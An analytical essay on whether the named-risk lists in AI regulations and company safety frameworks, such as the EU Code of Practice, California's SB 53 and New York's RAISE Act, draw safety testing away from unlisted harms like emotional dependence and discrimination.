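# Do risk lists in AI rules draw testing away from the harms they leave out?

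## What the rules list and what they leave open

Many rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) contain a risk list, a set of named dangers that developers must assess. The list may be in a law, a code of practice, a government order or a company's own policy. Most lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. The European Union's list also includes manipulation. A harm is unlisted under a rule if the rule does not name it among those developers must assess. Discrimination, emotional dependence on chatbots and damage to the environment are usually unlisted. Critics argue that the lists draw testing towards the named dangers and away from other harms. Defenders reply that developers would have left most unlisted harms untested anyway, and that a short list at least makes them test for the gravest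 dangers.

Mental health is a good example. Suppose a company plans to release a new chatbot model in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, requires the company to assess whether the model could help someone carry out a biological attack, however remote its staff think the danger is. The chapter lists "public mental health" only as an example of further risks the company should consider. If staff decide that the model's risk to mental health doesn't meet the chapter's definition of a systemic risk, the chapter doesn't require them to test for it before release. After release, the company must still report to regulators within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in serious harm to a person's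 mental health.

Suppose the company publishes detailed tests on biological weapons and nothing on emotional dependence. Readers can't tell from the published tests whether the list took staff and money away from a study of dependence that the company would otherwise have run, or whether the company never meant to run one.

### How developers test and report

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators pick a dangerous task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and build exercises that stand in for it. They then try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, extra computing time and better prompts, since a weak test could make the model look less capable than it is. They compare the result with a level the developer set beforehand. Evaluators also run red-teaming exercises, in which people attack the model's safeguards, and uplift studies,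 which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

How dangerous a model is depends not only on its capabilities but also on its propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, and on who uses it and how. A chatbot can encourage an unhealthy attachment without any rare skill, so a test of peak ability may reveal little about that harm. Measuring it could require months of data on real users.

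Developers report many of their safety test results in a system card, a document they publish with a model. They run some tests themselves (first-party evaluation), and outside groups run the rest (third-party evaluation). System cards are the main public record of what developers measure, but they include only what the developer chooses to publish.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. In it, the developer names the risks it tracks, sets capability levels for them and commits to certain safeguards when a model reaches each level. These frameworks now overlap heavily with government rules. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the EU chapter. A company that adapted the template would carry much of the EU's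 structure into its own policy, but the resemblance between rules and policies does not show which came first.

### The EU Code's open search and its four fixed risks

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The Act is vague about how to assess a systemic risk. The Code, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, sets out the steps, and regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code that month,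 while Meta refused to sign.

Measure 2.1 of the chapter combines an open search with a fixed list. The search is the Code's open clause, meaning wording that tells developers to look for further risks beyond the named ones. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Signatories compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. They work from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They must take into account outside research, what they know about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.
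2. They analyse the nature of each risk and its sources. The possible sources include capabilities and propensities, but also circumstances such as the number of people who use the model.
3. They decide which of the risks are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" in compiling the list. Besides public mental health, they cover major accidents, critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They also include illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A signatory has to consider these harms but may drop any of them at the third step.

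The fixed list, in Appendix 1.4, works differently. It contains four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must identify as systemic whatever its own analysis suggests:

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier for malicious people to obtain.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
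- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The scope of these entries matters as much as their titles. The entry on manipulation would cover a political campaign that used a model to deceive millions of voters. It would be a poor fit for a lonely user who grew dependent on a chatbot, because that can happen without anyone pursuing a strategy against a population. A test of persuasion over long conversations might still reveal something about both cases.

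An unlisted risk counts as systemic only if it has the three essential characteristics set out in Appendix 1.2.1. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that build on the model.

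The requirement about capabilities is the obstacle for emotional dependence. A company could argue that the harm is not specific to the frontier, because much weaker companion chatbots also foster dependence. The independent experts who chaired the drafting lent some support to this narrow reading in a statement issued with the chapter, where they urged the Commission to interpret the duties "as only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were worried about how many companies the rules would cover, but the same reading would also narrow the open search.

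The chapter also gives regulators grounds for a broader reading. Appendix 1.2.2 lists six contributing characteristics that count in favour of treating a risk as systemic. One is that the risk grows with the model's reach. Others concern how fast the harm happens, whether it sets off further harms, and how hard it is to reverse. Where the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories are to read it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that a model able to hold fluent, personal conversations with a very large number of people poses a different risk from a crude companion app. The text leaves this open to dispute, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

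That judgement determines how much work a signatory must do. For every risk it identifies as systemic, listed or unlisted, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, gather outside information, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. Under Appendix 3, evaluators need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. A company avoids all this work on mental health if it concludes that mental health is not a systemic risk, an option it does not have for the four specified risks.

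Measure 4.1 also treats specified and unlisted risks differently. Signatories must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the standard method is a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories may use other appropriate criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for unlisted risks. For risks with tiers, they must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. The four specified risks therefore always have capability thresholds and forecasts, while an unlisted risk may have neither.

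This flexibility is sensible because a harm that depends mostly on how people use a model may not fit a scale of capability levels, and a forced measure could be worse than a considered judgement. But it also means that a company can have much more numerical evidence about one harm than about another that is equally severe, even if it takes both seriously.

Testing for the listed risks could also uncover harms outside the list. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to include open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. The immediate purpose is to understand a risk already identified, but the evaluator may notice other problems along the way.

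Much of the evidence on how the open search works will not be public. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with documentation of how they identified and analysed its risks. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticised for reducing outside scrutiny. For changes to the list, the chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

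### The American lists

The United States has no federal list of comparable breadth in force. The broadest one was in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, dated 30 October 2023 in the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The order covered large models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its three examples of such tasks were making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to develop or use, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so its definition could in principle cover other dangers.

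The Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the federal government the results of their red-teaming. Until official testing guidance appeared, they had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Because the order required only disclosure, a developer that had run no tests on a subject had nothing to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the Biden administration's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

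California then wrote a list into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives a two-part definition of the term. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and that incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of the developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty threshold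 and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so it would not apply if a chatbot seriously harmed the mental health of thousands of users one at a time. It also excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

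From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies and models the law covers. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so a legislator would have to take up any new danger separately.

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way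 that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill also went further than SB 53 because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, it barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These terms are from the bill sent to the governor, who could still negotiate changes before signing.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, is much narrower. It directs agencies to build a classified process for assessing only the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading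 these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing, so its list formally binds the government's testers but not the developers. A further order, of 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition of the technology, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Rule | Named risks | Harm threshold | Open clause | Who may change the list |
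|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No figure; unlisted risks must have three essential characteristics | Yes: a search across five types of risk | The Commission, by revising the Code |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | CBRN; cyberattack; evasion of human control | "Serious risk", with no figure | Partial: the named risks were examples | The President |
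| California SB 53 (2025) | CBRN; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evasion of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act (bill as passed in 2025) | CBRN; serious crime without human intervention | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No | The legislature |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Cyber capabilities | No figure for harm; the NSA director sets a capability threshold | No | The President |

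Cyberattacks are the risk covered most consistently in the table, since even New York's broader wording about crimes would cover many of them. Every rule except the 2026 order lists CBRN weapons. Only the EU names manipulation as a risk and requires developers to search for further risks, and how well such a requirement works depends on whether anyone checks the search. None of the American rules prevents developers from testing for unlisted harms, so if the rules reduce that testing, they must do so indirectly, through budgets, staff time or habit.

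### Displacement, spillover and neglect

Displacement occurs when the list causes people to measure unlisted harms less than they would have without it. Spillover occurs when work on the listed risks causes people to measure unlisted harms more. Neglect occurs when a harm goes unmeasured for reasons that would exist with or without the list, such as the lack of a good test or of any customer or regulator asking about it.

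An imaginary developer employs twelve evaluators, three of whom study emotional dependence, when a new rule names cyberattacks. If the company moves two of the three to cyber work, that is displacement. If it instead hires four people for the cyber tests, and they build software for running long conversations that the dependence team then uses to double its output, that is spillover. If the company never had a dependence team and would not have set one up even without the rule, its lack of results on dependence is neglect.

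The comparison can be put in symbols. Let M₁ be the amount of testing that a particular unlisted harm receives with the list in place, and M₀ the amount it would have received at the same time without the list. The list's net effect is then

M₁ − M₀ = S − D,

where S is the testing added through spillover and D is the testing lost through displacement. Both can happen at once, and a net effect of zero may conceal some of each. Under pure neglect M₀ is zero. The list then has nothing to displace, and no quantity of missing tests can count as evidence against it.

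M₀ is never observed, and the amount of testing before the list may differ from it. Suppose that nobody tested for emotional dependence in 2023, when few people used companion chatbots, and that nobody tests for it now. Without a list, developers might have started such tests as the product spread. If so, the list prevented that growth in testing, and a comparison of the two dates would not show the displacement. A comparison can also suggest displacement where there was none, for example if a company cuts a study for lack of money in the same month that a rule takes effect.

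Better evidence comes from comparing developers bound by a list with similar developers that are not. If the bound companies go from eight studies of unlisted harms a year to five, while the others go from eight to seven, the general decline accounts for one of the three lost studies, and the other two are the estimated displacement. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the list. This is a strong assumption for AI, because companies choose whether to sign the EU Code, and those that sign may already differ from those that refuse. California's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which also have more money for testing of every kind.

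The small number of companies is another problem. The chairs of the EU chapter assumed when writing it that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules on systemic risk, so a change of policy at one of them could shift the average. The groups are also not well separated. Training a model at this scale is so expensive that, as CSET points out, a developer is unlikely to build a different one for each jurisdiction. A test run to meet the EU rules will usually cover the model the company sells in California, and a developer outside the EU Code may copy its competitors' tests.

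Changes to a list allow a sharper comparison because the harm stays much the same while its status changes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both changed the status of manipulation in their own frameworks. If testing for a risk rises when a company adds it and falls when the company drops it, listing probably affects how much that risk is tested. To learn whether listing also draws testing away from harms that were never on the list, a researcher would have to check whether testing for discrimination or emotional dependence fell when manipulation was added.

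Internal records would help most. Displacement requires listed and unlisted work to compete for something scarce, such as money, skilled staff, computing time or managers' attention before a release. If a budget moved from a team working on unlisted harms to one working on listed harms, with a memo citing the new rule as the reason, that would be close to direct proof. A new budget for the listed risks that left the old teams intact would count against displacement. A test for an unlisted harm that reused tools built for a listed one would suggest spillover, as would a discovery made during open-ended testing. The evidence would point to neglect if developers ignored the harm before any list existed, companies not subject to the list also ignore it, and researchers with no regulatory duties have also failed to find a workable test.

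Public documents rarely contain such detail, and a developer can stop publishing a test but continue to run it. Under the EU Code, it may send the AI Office an assessment of mental health risks that never appears in a system card. Under SB 53, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments but can choose whether to publish results on other harms. A list could therefore change which tests a developer publishes without changing which tests it runs, and anyone counting only published tests would mistake this for displacement.

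## The case that lists narrow what gets measured

Critics who expect lists to draw testing away from unlisted harms can draw on a familiar problem in the economics of work, which is that an employer who rewards one part of a job may get less of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

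A developer subject to a risk list is in a similar position. Its managers know that regulators will ask about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that probably no one will ask about emotional dependence. If the same staff study all three, the work on dependence is the easiest to cut.

### Two kinds of work at one developer

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent (such as a teacher) divides effort among several tasks for a principal (such as a school). The principal can base pay only on results it can observe. Effort is a burden to the agent, and the burden of one task may depend on how much of another the agent is already doing.

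A simplified version of the model fits AI testing. Let L be a developer's work on listed risks and U its work on unlisted harms. Each unit of listed work brings the developer a gain of a, for instance by satisfying regulators. Each unit of unlisted work brings a gain of b, which might come from a better reputation, fewer lawsuits or the staff's own concern about the harm. The total gain is aL + bU, and the work costs

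½(L² + U² + 2kLU).

Because of the squared terms, each further unit of work costs more than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other's cost. Doing more of one raises the cost of the other if k is positive and lowers it if k is negative.

The developer adds work of each kind until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. That happens when a = L + kU and b = U + kL, which together give

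U = (b − ka)/(1 − k²).

Suppose that b is 1, and that a new list raises a from 1 to 1.4.

| k | Listed work (L) before and after | Unlisted work (U) before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.20 | 0.67 → 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 → 1.40 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 → 2.53 | 2.00 → 2.27 |

The top row could describe a company where one small group of evaluators does everything. Unlisted work falls by 40%, which is displacement. Total testing still rises from 1.33 to 1.60, so the company could truthfully report that it does more safety testing than before. The middle row fits a company with separate teams and budgets, where the list has no effect on unlisted work. In the bottom row, the tools that staff build for the listed risks make other tests easier to run, which is spillover. In every row, each extra unit of listed work changes unlisted work by −k units.

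The direction of the effect therefore depends on k, and the theory does not specify its value. For much of their article, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that effort on one task fully substitutes for effort on another. Under that assumption, a reward for one task always draws attention from the others, but this result is not a finding about actual workplaces. When tasks help each other, they find a stronger case for rewarding the task that the principal can measure. Economists have looked for such effects in health care and schools. A researcher would need an AI developer's internal records of budgets and staff time to estimate k for that developer.

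The model can also produce neglect that the list didn't cause. If b is only 0.4 and k is 0.5, the formula gives a negative U both before and after the list, which in practice means no unlisted work. The developer already had too little reason to study the harm before the list existed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies carry over to AI rules, with some limits. One remedy is to offer no special reward for the measurable task. They show that if a homeowner cannot measure a builder's care, and a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner may do best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The result depends on the unmeasured work being indispensable. A critic could conclude from it that regulators should not single out any risks, but a legislator who thinks a biological attack far worse than any unlisted harm would deny that testing for unlisted harms is indispensable.

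Another remedy is to give measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could set up a separate team for unlisted harms, which would bring k closer to zero, although the teams would still compete for money and computing time. Regulators could also raise b. In the top row of the table, raising b from 1 to 1.2 would bring unlisted work back to 0.67. The EU Code's open search for further risks could raise b if regulators checked it closely.

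### How a list could lock in

The multitask model describes a single decision, but path dependence could make a list's effects last for years, even after its writers had changed their minds.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells the best-known story of this kind. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, typists learned it on that keyboard. This gave employers a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave new typists a reason to learn the layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the original reason for it. David attributed the outcome to three conditions: the machines and the skills were useful only together, the system became cheaper for everyone as more people joined it, and typists could not easily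 retrain.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built a general model of this kind of process, in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all newcomers value technology A at 10 points and technology B at 8, the other half have the opposite tastes, and each earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value. Once A is three users ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B get more from A, so everyone who arrives later chooses A. The order in which the first few people happened to arrive therefore decides the outcome. The winner may be the worse technology, and Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily displace it.

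A risk list could start a similar process in AI testing. After a law names cyberattacks, developers build suites of hacking exercises. Rerunning a suite on the next model takes little work, whereas someone would have to design the first good test of emotional dependence from scratch. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on the standard tests used to compare AI models, warns that benchmarks create "path dependencies" by favouring some research goals and stifling work that does not fit the dominant tests.

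The company also hires biologists and security specialists to run the suites. They then help decide what to test next year, and they are likely to propose what they know how to do. Like the typists, they cannot easily retrain, in their case as clinical psychologists. Outside evaluators invest in the same skills because those skills are in demand. A developer who later wants an independent study of an unlisted harm may find few people qualified to do it. The EU Code excuses signatories who search for qualified evaluators and find none, so a shortage could perpetuate itself.

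Published scores add to the pressure. When several companies report results on the same test, customers and journalists can compare them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how benchmarks become de facto standards, and how the laboratories that score highest gain praise, downloads, citations and public trust. A developer that publishes the first result on a new harm has no rival to beat and may only draw attention to a flaw in its own product.

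Finally, lawyers and policy staff reuse wording that regulators have accepted. METR put its safety framework template in the public domain, so any company may copy it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a standard taxonomy of dangerous capabilities. Companies would first agree on it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and national and international standards bodies could then adopt it. A shared taxonomy would make companies' policies easier to compare, but many organisations would then have to agree before a new risk could be added. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists such coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines as common sources of lock-in, and includes the leading laboratories' safety frameworks among the early choices that could have lasting effects.

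There are good reasons to doubt that this process would be strong. David himself cautioned that a single story could not establish "how much of the world works this way". Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, notes that critics have seriously contested the facts behind his examples, QWERTY and the victory of VHS over Betamax video. Developers also don't have to settle on one test suite the way a typist settles on one keyboard, because they can run as many as they can afford. Much of the software for testing models works for any subject. And because old tests soon become too easy for newer models, developers have to keep building new ones, which gives them regular chances to change what they test.

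Templates may be the weakest part of the argument for lock-in, because they can be revised quickly. METR based an earlier version of its template on the third draft of the EU Code and had released a new version by 13 August 2025, about a month after the final Code appeared. Specialist staff and outside evaluators are harder to replace. If they kept working on a subject long after it left a list, while demand for other skills went unmet, that would be evidence of lock-in. Researchers would still need to show that the list started it, since academic fashion or customers' worries can also make a test popular.

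### Dangers that no one has described

Some critics worry less about budgets than about harms that cannot yet be foreseen. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, but gave their own views. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines they cannot yet detect. They judge that the frameworks do best at the first task and largely ignore the last.

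They argue that mature industries assume "they will probably miss something important". Petroleum companies distinguish known risks, which they have formally documented, from unknown risks, which the organisation did not expect even if some employee did. After a failure or near miss, investigators try to move risks from the unknown group to the known one. Nuclear plant operators build in enough redundancy to recover even from several unprecedented failures.

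Collman and colleagues' main example from AI is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". It also promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues think these two statements contradict each other. To justify leaving extreme persuasion out, they would accept an estimate that its risk of catastrophe was below some stated percentage, but not a lack of understanding.

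*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate review, gives their complaint some support. One company's framework scored 0% for open-ended searches for new risks, whether by staff or outsiders. It also scored 0% for justifying its exclusions, which included manipulation and nuclear and radiological risks. However, both reviews assess companies' written policies, so they can show gaps but not whether the lists caused them. Anthropic said it left out persuasion because no one understood it well enough. That reason would apply with or without a list, which suggests neglect rather than a list as the cause.

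Collman and colleagues also want developers to estimate the total risk, including risks no one has identified, even if the number is a guess. Such an estimate might lead a company to stop, but evaluators could not use it to decide what to test. Investigations of near misses would be more useful for that, provided someone reports them to the people who maintain the list.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related argument about the conditions a danger must meet to be listed. OpenAI's framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and whose harm is either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The first version also had a risk category for "unknown unknowns", but the revision dropped it, and OpenAI now plans to update the framework once new risks become known. Mowshowitz calls the general approach of "only defend against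 moves I can lay out in detail" doomed, because a sufficiently capable system may find a move that nobody has spelled out.

The requirement that a threat be measurable could create a vicious circle, because a harm without a good test cannot qualify for the list, and an unlisted harm may attract little money for developing a test. OpenAI partly allowed for this by creating "research categories" for risks that may need monitoring later, and it moved autonomous replication there. Mowshowitz would keep lists, but he wants autonomous replication and persuasion returned to the main list and a standing category added for surprises. This suggests that he thinks listing a danger makes developers take it more seriously. A category for surprises would change testing only if a company gave people time to look for them. Whether his prediction of failure is right depends largely on how often serious harms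 arise from outside the lists.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, doubts that regulators can list the important harms in advance. He describes AI as part of a complex adaptive system, in which companies, users and institutions respond to each other and to the rules. Discrimination, for example, may result from a combination of a model, an employer's incentives and users' habits, even if none of them is a problem alone. Companies also adapt to whatever a regulator checks. They may redesign or relabel a product to stay out of a strict category, or pass responsibility to their customers. They then look more compliant, but the harm moves somewhere less visible.

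Paz writes about displaced harm, which is different from displaced measurement. A company could keep testing for discrimination as before while the harm moved to a customer's product. Paz also bases his argument on general properties of complex systems and offers no data on AI companies. He does not indicate how large the effect would be or when it would outweigh the harm that a rule prevents. To test his argument, researchers would need to track incidents among customers and smaller developers as well as the companies under the rule. His proposed remedies are less radical than his diagnosis, since they include monitoring and regular revision, which the EU Code already provides for.

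### Fundamental rights in the EU drafts

Critics in the EU were worried about harms that everyone involved already knew about. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, and that the second divided the risks into a main tier and "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, in March 2025, renamed the lower tier as risks for "potential consideration". Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, whereas Torchio and Goodger describe it as already optional in the second. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent were also on the optional list.

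The 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the European Commission, objected that the third draft had replaced "risk investigation and discovery" with "an optional risk selection process". The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group.

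The drafters gave several reasons for the change, including that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. They cited the EU's rules on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) finds gaps in these laws. The strictest duties on platforms apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. If bias comes from the underlying model, the company may have neither the duty nor the means to fix it. Lawyers can settle much of this part of the dispute by reading the laws, without data on developers.

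The drafters also argued that harm to people's rights depends on how other companies use a model, which its developer may not know. The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that regulators set safety standards for a car engine instead of certifying each vehicle that contains it. The comparison works better for a tendency built into the model, such as a prejudice learned from its training data, than for a harm that arises from one employer's hiring process. The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) moves partway towards the critics' position. It applies only to models, but it tells signatories to take account of the software that others may foreseeably build them into.

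The third draft also required optional risks to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. This is evidence that greater capability can make a harm worse, but it does not show that the harm is specific to the most advanced models, because smaller models were prejudiced too. The joint letter argues instead that a model's reach alone can make a risk systemic.

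CDT goes further and claims that the draft "actively dissuades providers" from assessing risks to fundamental rights. Outside assessors would need to examine only the risks the developer had selected, so they would have no duty to point out an omission. The joint letter adds that the draft could mislead developers about their legal duties and make protecting rights look like a business choice.

In the multitask model, this would be a fall in b. If a company's lawyers advised that tests for discrimination no longer help it comply with the law, and b fell from 1 to 0.8, unlisted work would fall from 1.00 to 0.80 even with k at zero. A list could therefore displace testing even at a company with separate teams and plenty of money. This is plausible because regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. But confirming it would require evidence from inside companies,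 such as legal advice or a cancelled study. The critics were also writing about a draft that had not taken effect.

Critics of the third draft were also comparing it with the longer list in the second. If the second draft would have required a company to run ten tests for discrimination and the third would have required none, the change removed ten required tests. Measuring displacement means comparing the third draft with no list at all. If the company would have run two tests without any Code and still ran two under the third draft, the draft displaced no tests, though critics could still fairly call it a missed opportunity.

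Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a company that hosts openly available AI models, criticised the same list from the opposite side. It argued that, of the four listed risks, only cyberattacks were concrete enough to measure and mitigate. It said developers had no scientifically accepted way to show that they had properly assessed the other three, and that large companies could produce results only "somewhat thematically related" to them. It also considered biological risks not immediate and loss of control close to science fiction, but it was written in March 2025, when models were far weaker. Its point about measurement gives critics of lists a separate concern, that a company could take money from a sound study of bias to pay for a poor study of manipulation.

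Readers disagree about how much the final Code changed. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that had criticised the drafts, welcomed the final text in its *GPAI Code of Practice* because it "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin pointed out that the compulsory list still excludes these risks, and concluded the drafters had tried to "split the difference". Both are partly right, because signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights but may still decide that none of them is systemic. Torchio and Goodger praised the removal of the tiers but asked the Commission's AI Office to add rights risks such as discrimination to the appendix in a future revision. They expect the next review by 2027.

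## The case for short, fixed lists

Defenders of short lists mostly accept that other harms matter. They want a separate procedure for a few extreme dangers, on top of whatever else a company does. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, sets out this view in detail in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum says many developers already have policies for a broad range of AI risks, and that safety frameworks add "an additional layer of scrutiny" for the most severe ones.

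The Forum considers this extra layer most valuable for risks with four features. The model must add to the danger that existing tools, such as search engines, already pose. The harm must be severe and widespread, and there must be a credible way for it to happen, even if it is unlikely. It must also be potentially instant or irreversible. Help with building a chemical weapon clearly has all four. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might lack the last one, because it develops gradually and the company can change the chatbot.

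### Named risks and enforcement

A named risk gives a regulator something definite to ask for. If a rule requires tests for cyberattacks and a company's report contains none, the gap is obvious. A general duty to look for serious risks is easier to meet on paper, because the company can send a memo saying that its staff considered mental health and decided the danger did not qualify. A regulator who disagrees must then show that the staff reasoned badly. *What is California's AI safety law*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, credits SB 53's catastrophic risk standard with creating a duty "that regulators and courts can evaluate".

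Colorado's experience gives this argument some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Colorado has imposed a duty of care on both developers and deployers of AI systems. In the podcast *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, said there had been "basically a complete breakdown" over how to implement the Colorado act. But the trouble in Colorado may have other causes, such as poor drafting or political conflict.

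Out of Control's blog post *More on SB 53* makes a similar complaint about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, calling its rules on how companies develop models "vague and impossible to comply with". But SB 1047 also focused on mass death and crippled infrastructure. If the bill was vague, it was vague about what companies had to do about those dangers, and a short list would not have fixed that.

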